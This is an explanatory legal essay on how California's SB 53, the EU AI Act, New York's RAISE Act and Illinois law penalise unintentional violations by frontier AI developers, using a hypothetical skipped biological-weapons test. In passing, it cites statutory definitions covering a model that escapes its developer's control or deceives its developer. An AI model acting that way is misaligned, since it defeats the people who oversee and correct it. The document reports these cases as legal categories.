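# Penalties for unintentional violations of AI safety laws

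## Violations, risks and states of mind

AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models. A company may have to publish a safety plan and follow it, for example. Companies can break such duties without meaning to, and sometimes without noticing. Lawmakers have to decide whether a company should pay a penalty for an unintentional violation, and whether it should pay more if the violation put lives at risk. California's legislature worked on this problem in 2025 while drafting Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, describes as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models.

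Suppose a large developer has published a plan to test every new model, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A team updates an existing model, assumes that "new model" doesn't include updates, and releases the update without testing it. A week later, an engineer in another department notices the mistake and runs the test. The model gives the kind of expert help that the plan treats as unsafe, and the company withdraws it. As far as anyone can tell, nobody used it to hurt people. Should the company pay a penalty, and if so, how large should it be?

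### What happened during the week

The company committed a violation when it breached a duty by releasing the update untested. For seven days, the model also made a mass killing somewhat more likely. Lawyers call this a material risk, meaning a risk serious enough to matter legally even if no injury results. No harm, meaning actual injury, occurred in this case.

Violations, risks and culpable states of mind can each occur without the others. A developer that posts a required report two days late commits a violation but endangers nobody. A developer whose plan never mentioned biological weapons could follow the plan exactly and still release a dangerous model. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a traffic citation, but no court will find the driver negligent, because negligence law requires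 an injury.

Risk is the hardest of these to define. If the late test had found no danger, the team would still have made the same mistake, but one could argue that it had endangered nobody. Yet an observer who knew only what the company knew on release day would have seen some danger in releasing an untested model, whatever the test later found. A penalty for violations that "create a material risk" could therefore depend on what the model turned out to be able to do, or on what a careful person could have foreseen. California's definition of catastrophic risk is closer to the second approach. The enacted text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a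 single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

### The duties a developer can break

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a plan describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about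 catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, also required a safety plan and incident reports.

Skipping the test violates the duty to comply with the framework, whatever anyone at the company believed. The company may also have violated the duty of truthfulness if its transparency report falsely described the update as released in line with the plan. SB 53 exempts false statements only if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless misreading meets the first condition but not the second.

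The reporting duty probably never arises, because most of the events that SB 53 counts as critical safety incidents involve actual harm, and the exception concerns a model that deceives its own developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 draft would have required developers to report the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in their own plans. The late test might well have triggered that duty. By September the legislature had dropped this category and, according to a second committee analysis, had limited others to events that result in harm. The reporting duty in SB 53 therefore depends largely on harm, but a developer can violate the duty to follow its plan without even creating a risk.

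### The scale of mental states

American criminal law's standard terms for a violator's state of mind come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes. The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and scholars, issued it in 1962. The code does not govern civil penalties like those in SB 53, but its terms are useful for sorting them. The table applies the terms to the company's attitude towards the breach itself.

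| State of mind | Meaning, in short | The skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (the code's "purposely") | The person's conscious aim is to act in that way or to bring about that result | Managers know that the plan demands the test, and skip it to keep a bad result off the record |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the relevant facts, or is practically certain of the result | Managers know that the plan demands the test and would like to run it, but they will not move the launch date |
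| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The team leader suspects that the plan covers updates and releases without asking |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk and was not | Nobody doubts the team's reading, although the next page of the plan lists updates as new models |
| No fault | None of the above | The wording supports both readings, the team takes careful advice and follows it, and a court later prefers the other reading |

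A company that misreads its own plan should rarely fall in the bottom row, since it chose the wording. A law can still penalise violators in that row, which is called strict liability. The *Model Penal Code* allows strict liability for minor offences, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ranked the first four states of mind in the same descending order of blame. According to the American Law Institute's website The ALI Adviser, the Court reasoned that a reckless or negligent person shows too little concern about a risk, whereas someone who acts with purpose or knowledge makes a deliberate choice, fully aware of the harm that will follow. Blame is not the only consideration. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about criminal threats, the Court settled on recklessness as the minimum,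 partly because requiring purpose or knowledge would have made it harder for states to act against dangerous threats. The more blameworthy the state of mind a statute requires, the more violators escape penalties because that state of mind can't be proved.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, negligence requires a gross departure from reasonable care, but in an ordinary civil suit a failure to take reasonable care is enough. Choi describes the civil standard as objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique. Following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is lax, but the standard does not require developers to adopt cutting-edge research that few have tried. Choi doubts that it works well where practitioners disagree deeply about good practice, as software developers long have. If AI developers turn out to be as divided, courts will find it hard to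 decide which unknowing violations were careless.

### Unintentional, unknowing and blameless

People often use these words interchangeably, but a penalty rule that did so would let off companies its drafters meant to penalize. Suppose the company runs the test, sees that the model can help build a weapon, and releases it anyway, hoping no one will ask. Any deaths would be unintentional, since nobody at the company wanted them, but the company knowingly ran the risk. A law that punished only intended harm would not cover this company, and probably not any other developer, because companies seldom want a catastrophe.

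An unknowing violation is a breach by someone who did not know of it, but that person may still be at fault. The misreading in the opening case was careless if a second look at the plan would have exposed it. If the team had instead run the right test, but a hidden fault in a supplier's software had returned the results of an older, safer model, the breach would still have been unknowing. It would also have been blameless if no reasonable check would have caught the fault. Knowing violations are not always worse than unknowing ones. A company that holds back a required report for a day to correct an error knowingly misses the deadline but does little wrong.

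A line between "knowing" and "unknowing" violations also puts some reckless violations in the same category as blameless ones. The team leader suspected that the plan covered updates but did not know that it did, so on a plain reading the reckless release counts as unknowing. The *Model Penal Code* reduces this problem by treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but a leader with only a moderate suspicion would still count as unknowing. Before the July 2025 amendments, SB 53 reserved its higher penalty for violations that were "willful or reckless", which would have included the team leader's release.

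A penalty can also depend on what the violator knew. In the opening case, the team knew that it had not run the test, but not that the plan required the test or that the model was dangerous. Under the *Model Penal Code*, ignorance of the law is not normally an excuse, while a mistake of fact can defeat a charge that requires knowledge. Misreading a company's safety plan could count as either kind of mistake. The plan is a private document, so misreading it looks like a mistake of fact, but SB 53 makes compliance with it a legal duty, so a court might treat the misreading as a mistake about the law. The July draft of SB 53 defined neither "knowing" nor "unknowing". Read naturally, its phrase "a knowing violation that creates a material risk" required awareness of the breach but not of the danger, and would have covered managers who deliberately skipped a test because they sincerely thought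 it pointless. Separate legal doctrines govern whose knowledge counts as the company's when one department knows something that another does not.

### Damages, punishment and civil penalties

The law can make a wrongdoer pay in several ways, which give different weight to harm and state of mind. Damages mainly compensate a victim, who has to show an injury and prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not. No one could claim damages in the opening case because no injury occurred.

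Criminal punishment condemns the offender on behalf of the public. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including one of the mental states in the table. The prosecutor does not always have to prove harm, because a legislature can define a crime by conduct alone, as with drunk driving. However, SB 53 creates no crimes, and a prosecutor would struggle to charge an honest misreading under any other criminal statute.

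A civil penalty is money that a violator pays to the state for breaking a law, without a conviction and usually without proof that anyone was harmed. Its main purpose is to make violations expensive enough that companies try to avoid them. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for one. The penalty section ties the amount to the severity of the violation and mentions neither harm nor state of mind. It also doesn't specify a standard of proof, whereas the act's whistleblower provisions do, so the ordinary civil standard presumably applies.

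So the civil penalty is the only one of these sanctions that could apply to the company in the opening case. If the law also excused unknowing violations from civil penalties, the company would owe nothing for the week its model was on the market.

### Four kinds of violation

Violations can be sorted into four categories by whether they were knowing and whether they created a risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection based the July 2025 version of SB 53 on these categories, and gave late publication of a report as its example of the mildest.

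| | No material risk | Material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Unknowing violation** | Staff overlook a deadline and publish a required report late | **Disputed:** a team misreads the plan, skips the test and releases a dangerous model |
| **Knowing violation** | The company holds back a report past the deadline to correct an error | Managers know that the plan demands the test, skip it and release a dangerous model |

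Three of the cells are fairly easy to rank. A late report that nobody noticed deserves the lightest response, a deliberate breach that endangers lives deserves the heaviest, and a deliberate but harmless breach belongs somewhere between. The top-right cell is harder because the blame is low but the danger is high. Someone who grades penalties by blame will want to treat the misread plan much like the late report, while someone who grades them by danger will answer that the model was just as able to help a killer as if the managers had skipped the test on purpose.

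The committee placed the disputed cell on the same tier as knowing violations that endanger nobody. Maximum penalties across the tiers ran from $10,000 to $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' summary in *SB 53* (2025). Everyone in the cell faced the same maximum, from the team leader who suspected the truth and released anyway to the company whose supplier sent it the wrong results. A court could have penalised the team leader's company more heavily within that maximum, but the draft did not instruct it to.

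## California's proposal to grade penalties by knowledge and risk

SB 53 had three different penalty clauses between July and September 2025. The first set a higher penalty for "willful or reckless" violations, the second used the four-way scale, and the third, which is now law, makes the penalty depend on the "severity" of the violation. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had tied penalties mainly to harm in a 2024 bill, SB 1047.

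### Penalties for harm in SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that took about 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safety protocols and hire outside auditors, and it would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the July analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have faced penalties if its model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model with $100 million of computing costs, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat offence.

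Under this formula, the maximum penalty depended only on the cost of the model and on whether the offence was a repeat, so a developer that had knowingly risked lives faced the same maximum as one that had made an honest mistake. In the case of the skipped test, nobody was hurt, so the state would have had to show that a week on the market put the public in imminent danger. It might well have failed without evidence that someone was trying to build a weapon.

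Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large systems, but he also called for "severe consequences for bad actors". "Bad actors" suggests people who do wrong on purpose, so the phrase gives little guidance on how to treat a developer that breaks a rule by accident.

SB 53 dropped the ban on dangerous releases and relied on disclosure instead. A penalty for causing harm would have been a poor fit, because a missing report rarely injures anyone by itself.

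### From "willful or reckless" to a scale of caps

The 8 July 2025 version of the proposal had two penalty caps but left both amounts blank. One cap was for ordinary violations and the other, presumably higher, was for willful or reckless ones. The cap did not depend on how dangerous a violation was, so if nobody had acted willfully or recklessly, a release that endangered thousands of people fell under the same cap as a late report.

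The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called these provisions vague, and Wiener agreed to replace them with the amendments in its analysis of 16 July. The new caps depended on whether the violation was knowing and whether it created "a material risk of death, serious physical injury, or a catastrophic risk":

- An unknowing violation that created no such risk carried a penalty of up to $10,000.
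- A knowing violation without the risk, or an unknowing violation with it, carried up to $100,000.
- A knowing violation that created the risk carried up to $1 million the first time and up to $10 million for each one after that.

The lowest tier included a right to cure, which gave a developer 30 days after the Attorney General notified it of its first violation in that tier to correct the violation without penalty. If a document was late, publishing it cured the violation. The clause limited this grace period to a first violation, although the committee's commentary described it as if it covered the whole tier.

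A developer that received the Attorney General's notice would have known of its violation, so staying silent would presumably have counted as a knowing violation and raised the cap to $100,000. The $10,000 penalty would therefore have applied mainly to developers that made a second innocent mistake after correcting the first.

The higher tiers had no right to cure. That is sensible for a dangerous release, because withdrawing a model doesn't erase what its users have already learned from it. It is harsher on a company that knowingly delays a report by a day to correct an error. That company would have faced a penalty of up to $100,000, with no grace period.

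The same amendments required annual outside audits from 2030 and capped an auditor's penalty at $10,000, regardless of what the auditor knew. An auditor that deliberately hid a dangerous lapse would have faced the same maximum penalty as a developer that missed a deadline by mistake.

### How the caps multiply

The maximum penalty rose tenfold for each of two conditions: the violation was knowing, or it created a material risk. For a first violation, the maximum was $10,000 if neither condition applied, $100,000 if one did, and $1 million if both did. A company that carelessly released a model that could help someone commit mass murder therefore faced the same maximum as one that deliberately but harmlessly filed a report a day late.

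One argument for multiplying is that it fits the common view that breaking a rule on purpose is worse when lives depend on the rule. Knowledge added $90,000 to the cap when nobody was in danger and $900,000 when somebody was. A defender of the scale could add that the sums were only maximums, so a court could have fined the late filer a few hundred dollars and the careless releaser the full $100,000.

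However, the court could not have imposed more than $100,000 for the careless release, and dangers differ in size by far more than a factor of ten. The risk tier covered any material risk to people, so an unknowing violation that endangered one user had the same cap as one that endangered a city. The scale also ignored most dangers to property, which counted only under the definition of catastrophic risk, and that requires more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that threatened $900 million of property and no people would have counted as creating no material risk.

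The proposal raised the penalty cap for repeat violations only if they were knowing and created a risk. A developer could have misread its plan five times, released a dangerous model each time, and still faced no more than $100,000 per release. By the third release, a court might have suspected that the developer knew it was violating the plan, but the clause set no higher cap for repeated carelessness.

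The violation itself also had to create the risk. That link is clear when a company releases a model without running a test that would have kept it off the market. It is much less clear for duties that concern documents. If a developer publishes an accurate report on a dangerous model two weeks late, the delay may not have made the model any more dangerous. Failing to report an incident is easier to connect to danger, because officials cannot respond to a threat they have not heard of. Since most of SB 53's duties concern documents, many violations would probably have stayed in the lower tiers even if the model was dangerous.

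### Knowing the breach and knowing the danger

In the July clause, "knowing" described the violation, not the risk. The difference matters when a company knows about only one of them. For example, suppose two developers have each published a plan that promises two weeks of testing by outside experts before any release.

The first company's own tests show that its new model gives real help with making a pathogen, but the executives decide that the benefits justify the danger. They release the model to business customers without outside testing because they sincerely but wrongly believe that the plan exempts such customers. The company knows of the danger but not of the breach, so this is an unknowing violation that creates a material risk, for which the proposal capped the penalty at $100,000.

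The second company's own tests find nothing. Its managers know the plan requires two weeks of outside testing, but they stop after one because they sincerely believe the model is harmless. It is actually as dangerous as the first company's model. This company knew of the breach but not the danger, so the proposal capped its penalty at $1 million. The cap would have been $100,000 if the model had been harmless.

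Many people would blame the first company more, since its executives knew they were risking other people's lives. The scale is easier to defend if the penalty is meant to make companies keep their published promises. A plan requires outside testing partly because developers can be sincerely wrong about their own models, and the second company stopped the check that might have corrected its mistake. Even so, it is hard to see why the first company's maximum penalty should be 90% lower because it misread a document it wrote itself.

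A court might have tried to avoid this result by reading "knowing" to require knowledge of the risk as well as the breach. The middle tier would have made that reading difficult, because it included "a knowing violation that does not create a material risk". Nobody can know of a risk that doesn't exist, so "knowing" there can only have meant knowledge of the breach, and courts usually give a word the same meaning throughout a clause.

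The 8 July wording would probably have treated the two companies more evenly. The second company's breach was willful. The first company's case is less certain, because "reckless" could refer to the chance of breaking the plan or to the danger to the public. But executives who release a model they know is dangerous are at least close to reckless in the usual sense. A top tier for companies that knew of either the breach or the danger would have covered both companies.

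Some of the duties already depended on what the developer knew. In every version, a developer had 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, so a developer that never discovered the incident could not miss the deadline. A developer could have unknowingly failed to report only if its staff knew what had happened but forgot the deadline or did not realise that the law covered the event.

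### The enacted clause

The amendments of 5 September removed the tiers. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the Senate Rules Committee (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

The penalty clause is now in the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025). It applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a document that complies with the law, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework. The penalty is "dependent upon the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The clause contains no express mental-state requirement, no separate tier for dangerous violations, and no higher cap for repeat violations. The right to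 cure was also removed.

| Violation | Draft of 8 July | Amendments of 16 July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | Lower cap, or higher if reckless (amounts blank) | $10,000, with a right to cure the first | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with material risk | Lower cap, or higher if reckless (amounts blank) | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, no material risk | Higher cap if willful (amount blank) | $100,000 | $1 million |
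| Knowing, with material risk | Higher cap if willful (amount blank) | $1 million, then $10 million for repeats | $1 million |

Some secondary sources still present the $10 million tier as law, but it was only a proposal. The Senate Rules Committee's official summary can also mislead, because its list of punishable breaches omits failures to report incidents, which the enacted clause includes.

Since July, the maximum penalty for an unknowing violation has risen tenfold if the violation creates a material risk and a hundredfold if it endangers nobody. Only repeated, knowing and dangerous violations have a lower maximum than before. A court can still set a small penalty for a small breach.

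The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law without facing this penalty. The clause also doesn't specify how to count violations. A company that skipped a required test and then wrongly claimed to have followed its plan might have committed two violations, with a combined maximum of $2 million.

The third feature is a change to the developer's duty. The July draft required developers to "write, implement" and publish a safety plan. The enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, adds the words "comply with". Under the July wording, a company that missed one test could have argued that it had still implemented its plan, but that argument is much weaker under the enacted text. The legislature thus made it clearer that a single lapse is a violation, and in the same set of amendments it removed the lower penalty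 caps for unknowing violations.

### The good-faith exception

The ban on false and misleading statements is the only part of the scheme with an express fault rule. In AGORA's copy of the act, the ban exempts only statements that were both honest and reasonable. A developer that wrongly says it ran every test is exempt if it relied on a supplier's records and no sensible check would have revealed the error. The exemption does not cover a developer that makes the same claim without looking at any records, even if it sincerely believes the claim, or one that knows its statement is misleading, even if the statement would seem plausible to an outsider.

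A false statement leads to a penalty only if the developer was dishonest or careless. The other three kinds of breach have no exception for developers who were honest and careful. If a hidden fault in a supplier's software causes a company to run the wrong test, the company can escape a penalty for saying that it followed its framework, but it has still failed to follow it. Courts often infer from a contrast like this that legislators wanted the exception only where they wrote it, so the most natural reading is that the law imposes strict liability for missing documents and for failing to follow a framework.

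Developers can soften that rule because they write the frameworks. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" testing, security and other subjects, but leaves much of the content to the company. A company that promises to run a particular test on every model breaks its promise whenever the test doesn't happen. If it promises only to make reasonable efforts to run the test, an innocent failure may not be a breach.

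### What supporters and opponents asked for

The bill's sponsors were advocacy organisations, including Encode and the Secure AI Project. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July, the Secure AI Project and its allies described the requirements as minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily, but did not argue for any particular scale of penalties. The AI developer Anthropic, which supported the bill in September, wrote that companies would have to answer for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". It warned that without the law, competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety programmes. This is an argument for penalising broken commitments, but Anthropic did not discuss how the law should treat a company that broke one by mistake.

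The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the proposal, complained in July that the definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that it could penalise developers acting responsibly. It also objected that companies might face liability for what a model could enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. The second objection is to penalising risk at all, whatever the company knew.

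The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups asked for narrower changes. They wanted the ban on false statements to cover only those made "intentionally", or at least "intentionally or recklessly", and pointed out that a person can act knowingly without consciously aiming to bring about the result. They did not request the same standard for the other duties, but they asked for a right to cure of at least 60 days and for enforcement against material failures instead of technical paperwork errors.

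The trade groups got part of what they wanted. The good-faith exception protects honest, careful speakers, but the trade groups' standard would also have protected careless ones. The 30-day right to cure was dropped. In September, the Chamber of Commerce and two of the trade groups protested that the bill now exposed developers to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They were right about the maximum, but a court that has to consider severity is unlikely to impose anything close to it for a late report. The July scale would have addressed more of this complaint, since it capped the fine for an innocent paperwork error at $10,000 and let the developer cure the first one without a penalty.

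It is unclear why the drafters removed the tiers. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. It notes the removal of the tiers separately and gives no reason for it. The Senate Rules Committee's summary of the final bill describes the new clause without mentioning the old one. Opponents' dislike of large penalties would explain lowering the top tier, but not removing the bottom one, which was the most favourable to industry. The drafters may have wanted a simpler clause, or to spare the Attorney General from having to prove what a company knew, but these are guesses.

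The committee also called the final penalties much more lenient than those in SB 1047. They are smaller, since SB 53's $1 million maximum is a tenth of SB 1047's first-offence maximum for a model with $100 million of computing costs. But SB 53 allows a penalty when a developer breaks its own framework, without proof of harm or imminent danger.

### Whether "severity" includes blame

The act does not define "severity", so courts will have to decide whether a deliberate violation is more severe than an accidental one with the same consequences. The drafting history supports both answers.

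In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that its middle tier reflected a higher level of "potential harm or culpability", and described knowing violations that endangered people as the most serious offences. The committee evidently thought that both blame and danger could make a violation more serious. In its findings, which AGORA reproduces with the act, the legislature says that public safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Treating a careless developer more harshly than a careful one would be consistent with that statement. Judges also have a practical reason to consider blame, because many of the violations that the clause covers involve no harm and little danger. A judge who has to compare two late reports will need to consider other factors, such as how long each delay lasted and whether it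 was deliberate.

Two drafts mentioned the violator's state of mind, but the enacted clause does not. A company that had broken its framework on purpose could argue that the legislature considered grading penalties by knowledge and decided against it. It could add that severity ordinarily describes how bad an event is, not why someone caused it. The first argument is weaker than it seems, because removing fixed caps for each state of mind does not forbid a judge to consider state of mind. The clause probably allows a court to take blame into account but does not require it to.

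The Attorney General can also consider blame when choosing which cases to bring. The Senate Rules Committee reported an estimate that the state's Department of Justice would need eight staff for its work under the bill, at about $2 million a year. A team of that size is unlikely to spend much time suing developers over reports they published late.

The July draft capped the penalty at $100,000 for the company that misread its plan and released a dangerous model for a week. The enacted law raised that cap to $1 million. The company could argue for a much smaller penalty because it made an honest mistake, found it within days and withdrew the model. The Attorney General could reply that the public was in just as much danger as if the managers had skipped the test on purpose. The clause does not specify how much weight the judge should give either argument.

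## Fault requirements in other AI laws and bills

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models only if they were at least negligent. California's SB 53 has no such general condition. New York and Illinois have mostly followed SB 53's wording, but with higher penalties for repeat violations. A Rhode Island bill would have made developers pay for some accidents however careful they had been, while a separate Illinois bill would have protected even careless developers from liability for mass-casualty events.

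### Negligence as the minimum in the EU

The AI Act regulates "providers" of general-purpose AI models, broadly the companies that develop them and offer them in the EU. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which have to test the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

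The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for a breach that would cost it at most $1 million in California.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the relevant provisions of the act, gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information, or fails to give it access to a model, among other violations. The fault requirement applies to all of them, so an honest and careful company has an express defence whatever the breach. In California, such a company has an express defence only if its breach was a false statement.

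The Commission can fine a provider on any of these grounds without showing that the breach harmed anyone or made anyone less safe. A provider that carelessly skips an evaluation the act requires can therefore owe a fine even if the model later proves harmless. The Commission could not fine a provider that ran the evaluation but got the wrong results because of a supplier's undetectable fault.

The maximum penalty is the same for careless and deliberate breaches. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount. Fault is not on that list, although the Commission would probably treat a deliberate breach as graver than an accidental one.

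### What a company has to have known

Article 101 does not define negligence or specify whose negligence counts when the provider is a company. The closest guidance comes from two judgments of 5 December 2023, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the rules on fines in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Berlin's data-protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than it needed. A Berlin court closed the case because German law required the authority to trace the offence to a particular person, such as a manager, before it could fine the company.

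The Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) that an authority can fine a company under the GDPR without identifying the individual at fault or showing that management took part in the breach or knew about it. The authority must still show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Court held that a company meets this condition if it "could not be unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised it was breaking the GDPR.

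The other judgment, C-683/21, concerned a contact-tracing app that a Lithuanian public health body had commissioned from a private company during the COVID-19 pandemic. The data-protection authority fined both. The Court repeated that a fine requires intent or negligence. It added that an authority can fine an organisation for what a contractor does with personal data on its behalf, unless the contractor pursued its own purposes or departed so far from the arrangement that the organisation could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to it.

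These judgments interpret a different law, so they don't settle what Article 101 means. They are still likely to be influential, because the same Court can review the Commission's fines under the AI Act. The Court also took its "could not be unaware" test from competition law, under which the Commission has long fined companies for intentional or negligent infringements. If the Court applies the test to AI developers, a company whose team carelessly misread the rules can be fined even if its executives had never heard of the release.

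In *Schenker* (2013), the Court held that a company could not avoid a fine for breaking competition law merely because a lawyer had wrongly told it that its conduct was legal. Under that approach, a developer that followed careful but mistaken advice about an unclear duty might count as negligent, even though most people would call it blameless. The developer could reply that companies can consult decades of decisions on competition law, whereas the AI Act's duties are new and leave a lot to technical judgment. If experts disagreed about what a duty required, it is hard to say that a company could not have been unaware that it was in breach.

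The Lithuanian judgment suggests that a developer could be responsible for an outside testing firm's carelessness, but it is a weaker guide because it depends on detailed GDPR rules about organisations and the contractors that process data for them. The AI Act has no equivalent rules for firms that test models.

### Fault as a factor in Article 99

National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, including its bans on certain uses of AI and its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a vendor's summary, lists the maximum fines under Article 99 as €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for supplying incorrect information.

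Article 99 does not expressly require fault. It lists "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the circumstances authorities should consider when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. Read literally, the article makes fault relevant to the amount but still allows a small fine on a company that was not at fault.

*Deutsche Wohnen* casts doubt on the literal reading. The GDPR's list of circumstances contains the same phrase, and the Court relied partly on that list when it concluded that authorities could not fine a company that was not at fault. Such a company could ask a court to draw the same conclusion from Article 99.

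There are good arguments against applying the Court's fault requirement for GDPR fines to Article 99 of the AI Act. The GDPR sets the conditions for its fines itself, while the AI Act tells each member state to set its own rules on penalties, within limits. The Court also relied on a GDPR paragraph about intentional or negligent breaches of several provisions, and Article 99 has no equivalent. The drafters of the AI Act made intent or negligence an explicit condition for fines under Article 101, which suggests that they would have done the same in Article 99 if they had wanted to require fault there. A member state that wants to fine blameless companies therefore has a better case than it had under the GDPR, but it is uncertain whether the Court would accept it.

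### New York's change from knowledge to reasonableness

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains that the act's original text prohibited large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety plans and incident disclosures. A company that told the public it had run every test without checking its records would not have broken this rule if it believed the claim. The Attorney General would have had to prove that the company knew the claim was false.

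The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer includes the word "knowingly". It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages that risk, and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It has the same good-faith exception as California's law, but a company that makes such a statement without checking its records would now be liable.

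The amendment made the law stricter on false statements but more lenient in two other ways. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The legislature also removed a ban on releasing dangerous models. According to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, the original version barred companies from deploying a model if doing so could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

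That ban would have been important for unknowing violations because it depended on how dangerous the release was, regardless of whether the developer had kept a promise or anyone had been hurt. The company that misread its plan and released a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon might have broken the ban whatever its staff believed, although a court might have asked what a careful developer would have foreseen. Under the new text, the same company's main violation is failing to follow its framework, and the first penalty for that can't exceed $1 million.

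The penalty clause in the new text, like California's, ties the amount to the severity of the violation and does not specify a state of mind. Of the breaches it covers, only false statements have an exception for careful companies. The act allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for any "harm, injury or damage". That might help a developer whose supplier caused an accident, but failing to follow a framework is a violation even without an accident.

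New York also gives developers less room than California does to soften their frameworks, because it requires each developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" testing and other subjects, not just how it approaches them.

The reporting duty depends on what the developer knows. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. The deadline therefore starts when engineers learn that a model escaped the company's control and that someone was injured as a result, even if they don't think of this as a "critical safety incident". If nobody at the company has learned the relevant facts, the deadline doesn't start, even if that is because nobody looked.

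### Illinois and the price of repetition

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The penalty clause in the version that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) is nearly the same as New York's. It requires no particular state of mind, bases the amount on severity, and exempts false statements only if they were honest and reasonable. The signed act has maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

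In New York and Illinois, the higher maximum for repeat violations applies even if every violation was an honest mistake. If a company misreads its plan on five separate releases, and each release counts as one violation, the maximum total penalty is $13 million in either state and $5 million in California. Under California's abandoned July draft, the maximum would have been $500,000 if the company never realised its mistake, even if all five models were dangerous.

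A rule like this penalises companies that fail to learn from their mistakes, without requiring the state to prove what they knew. But neither clause says that the earlier violation must have been serious or of the same kind, which can produce odd results. A company that publishes a report late and then carelessly releases a dangerous model faces a maximum of $1 million for the report and $3 million for the release. If the order is reversed, the late report has the higher maximum, though a judge who considers severity would presumably not impose the full amount.

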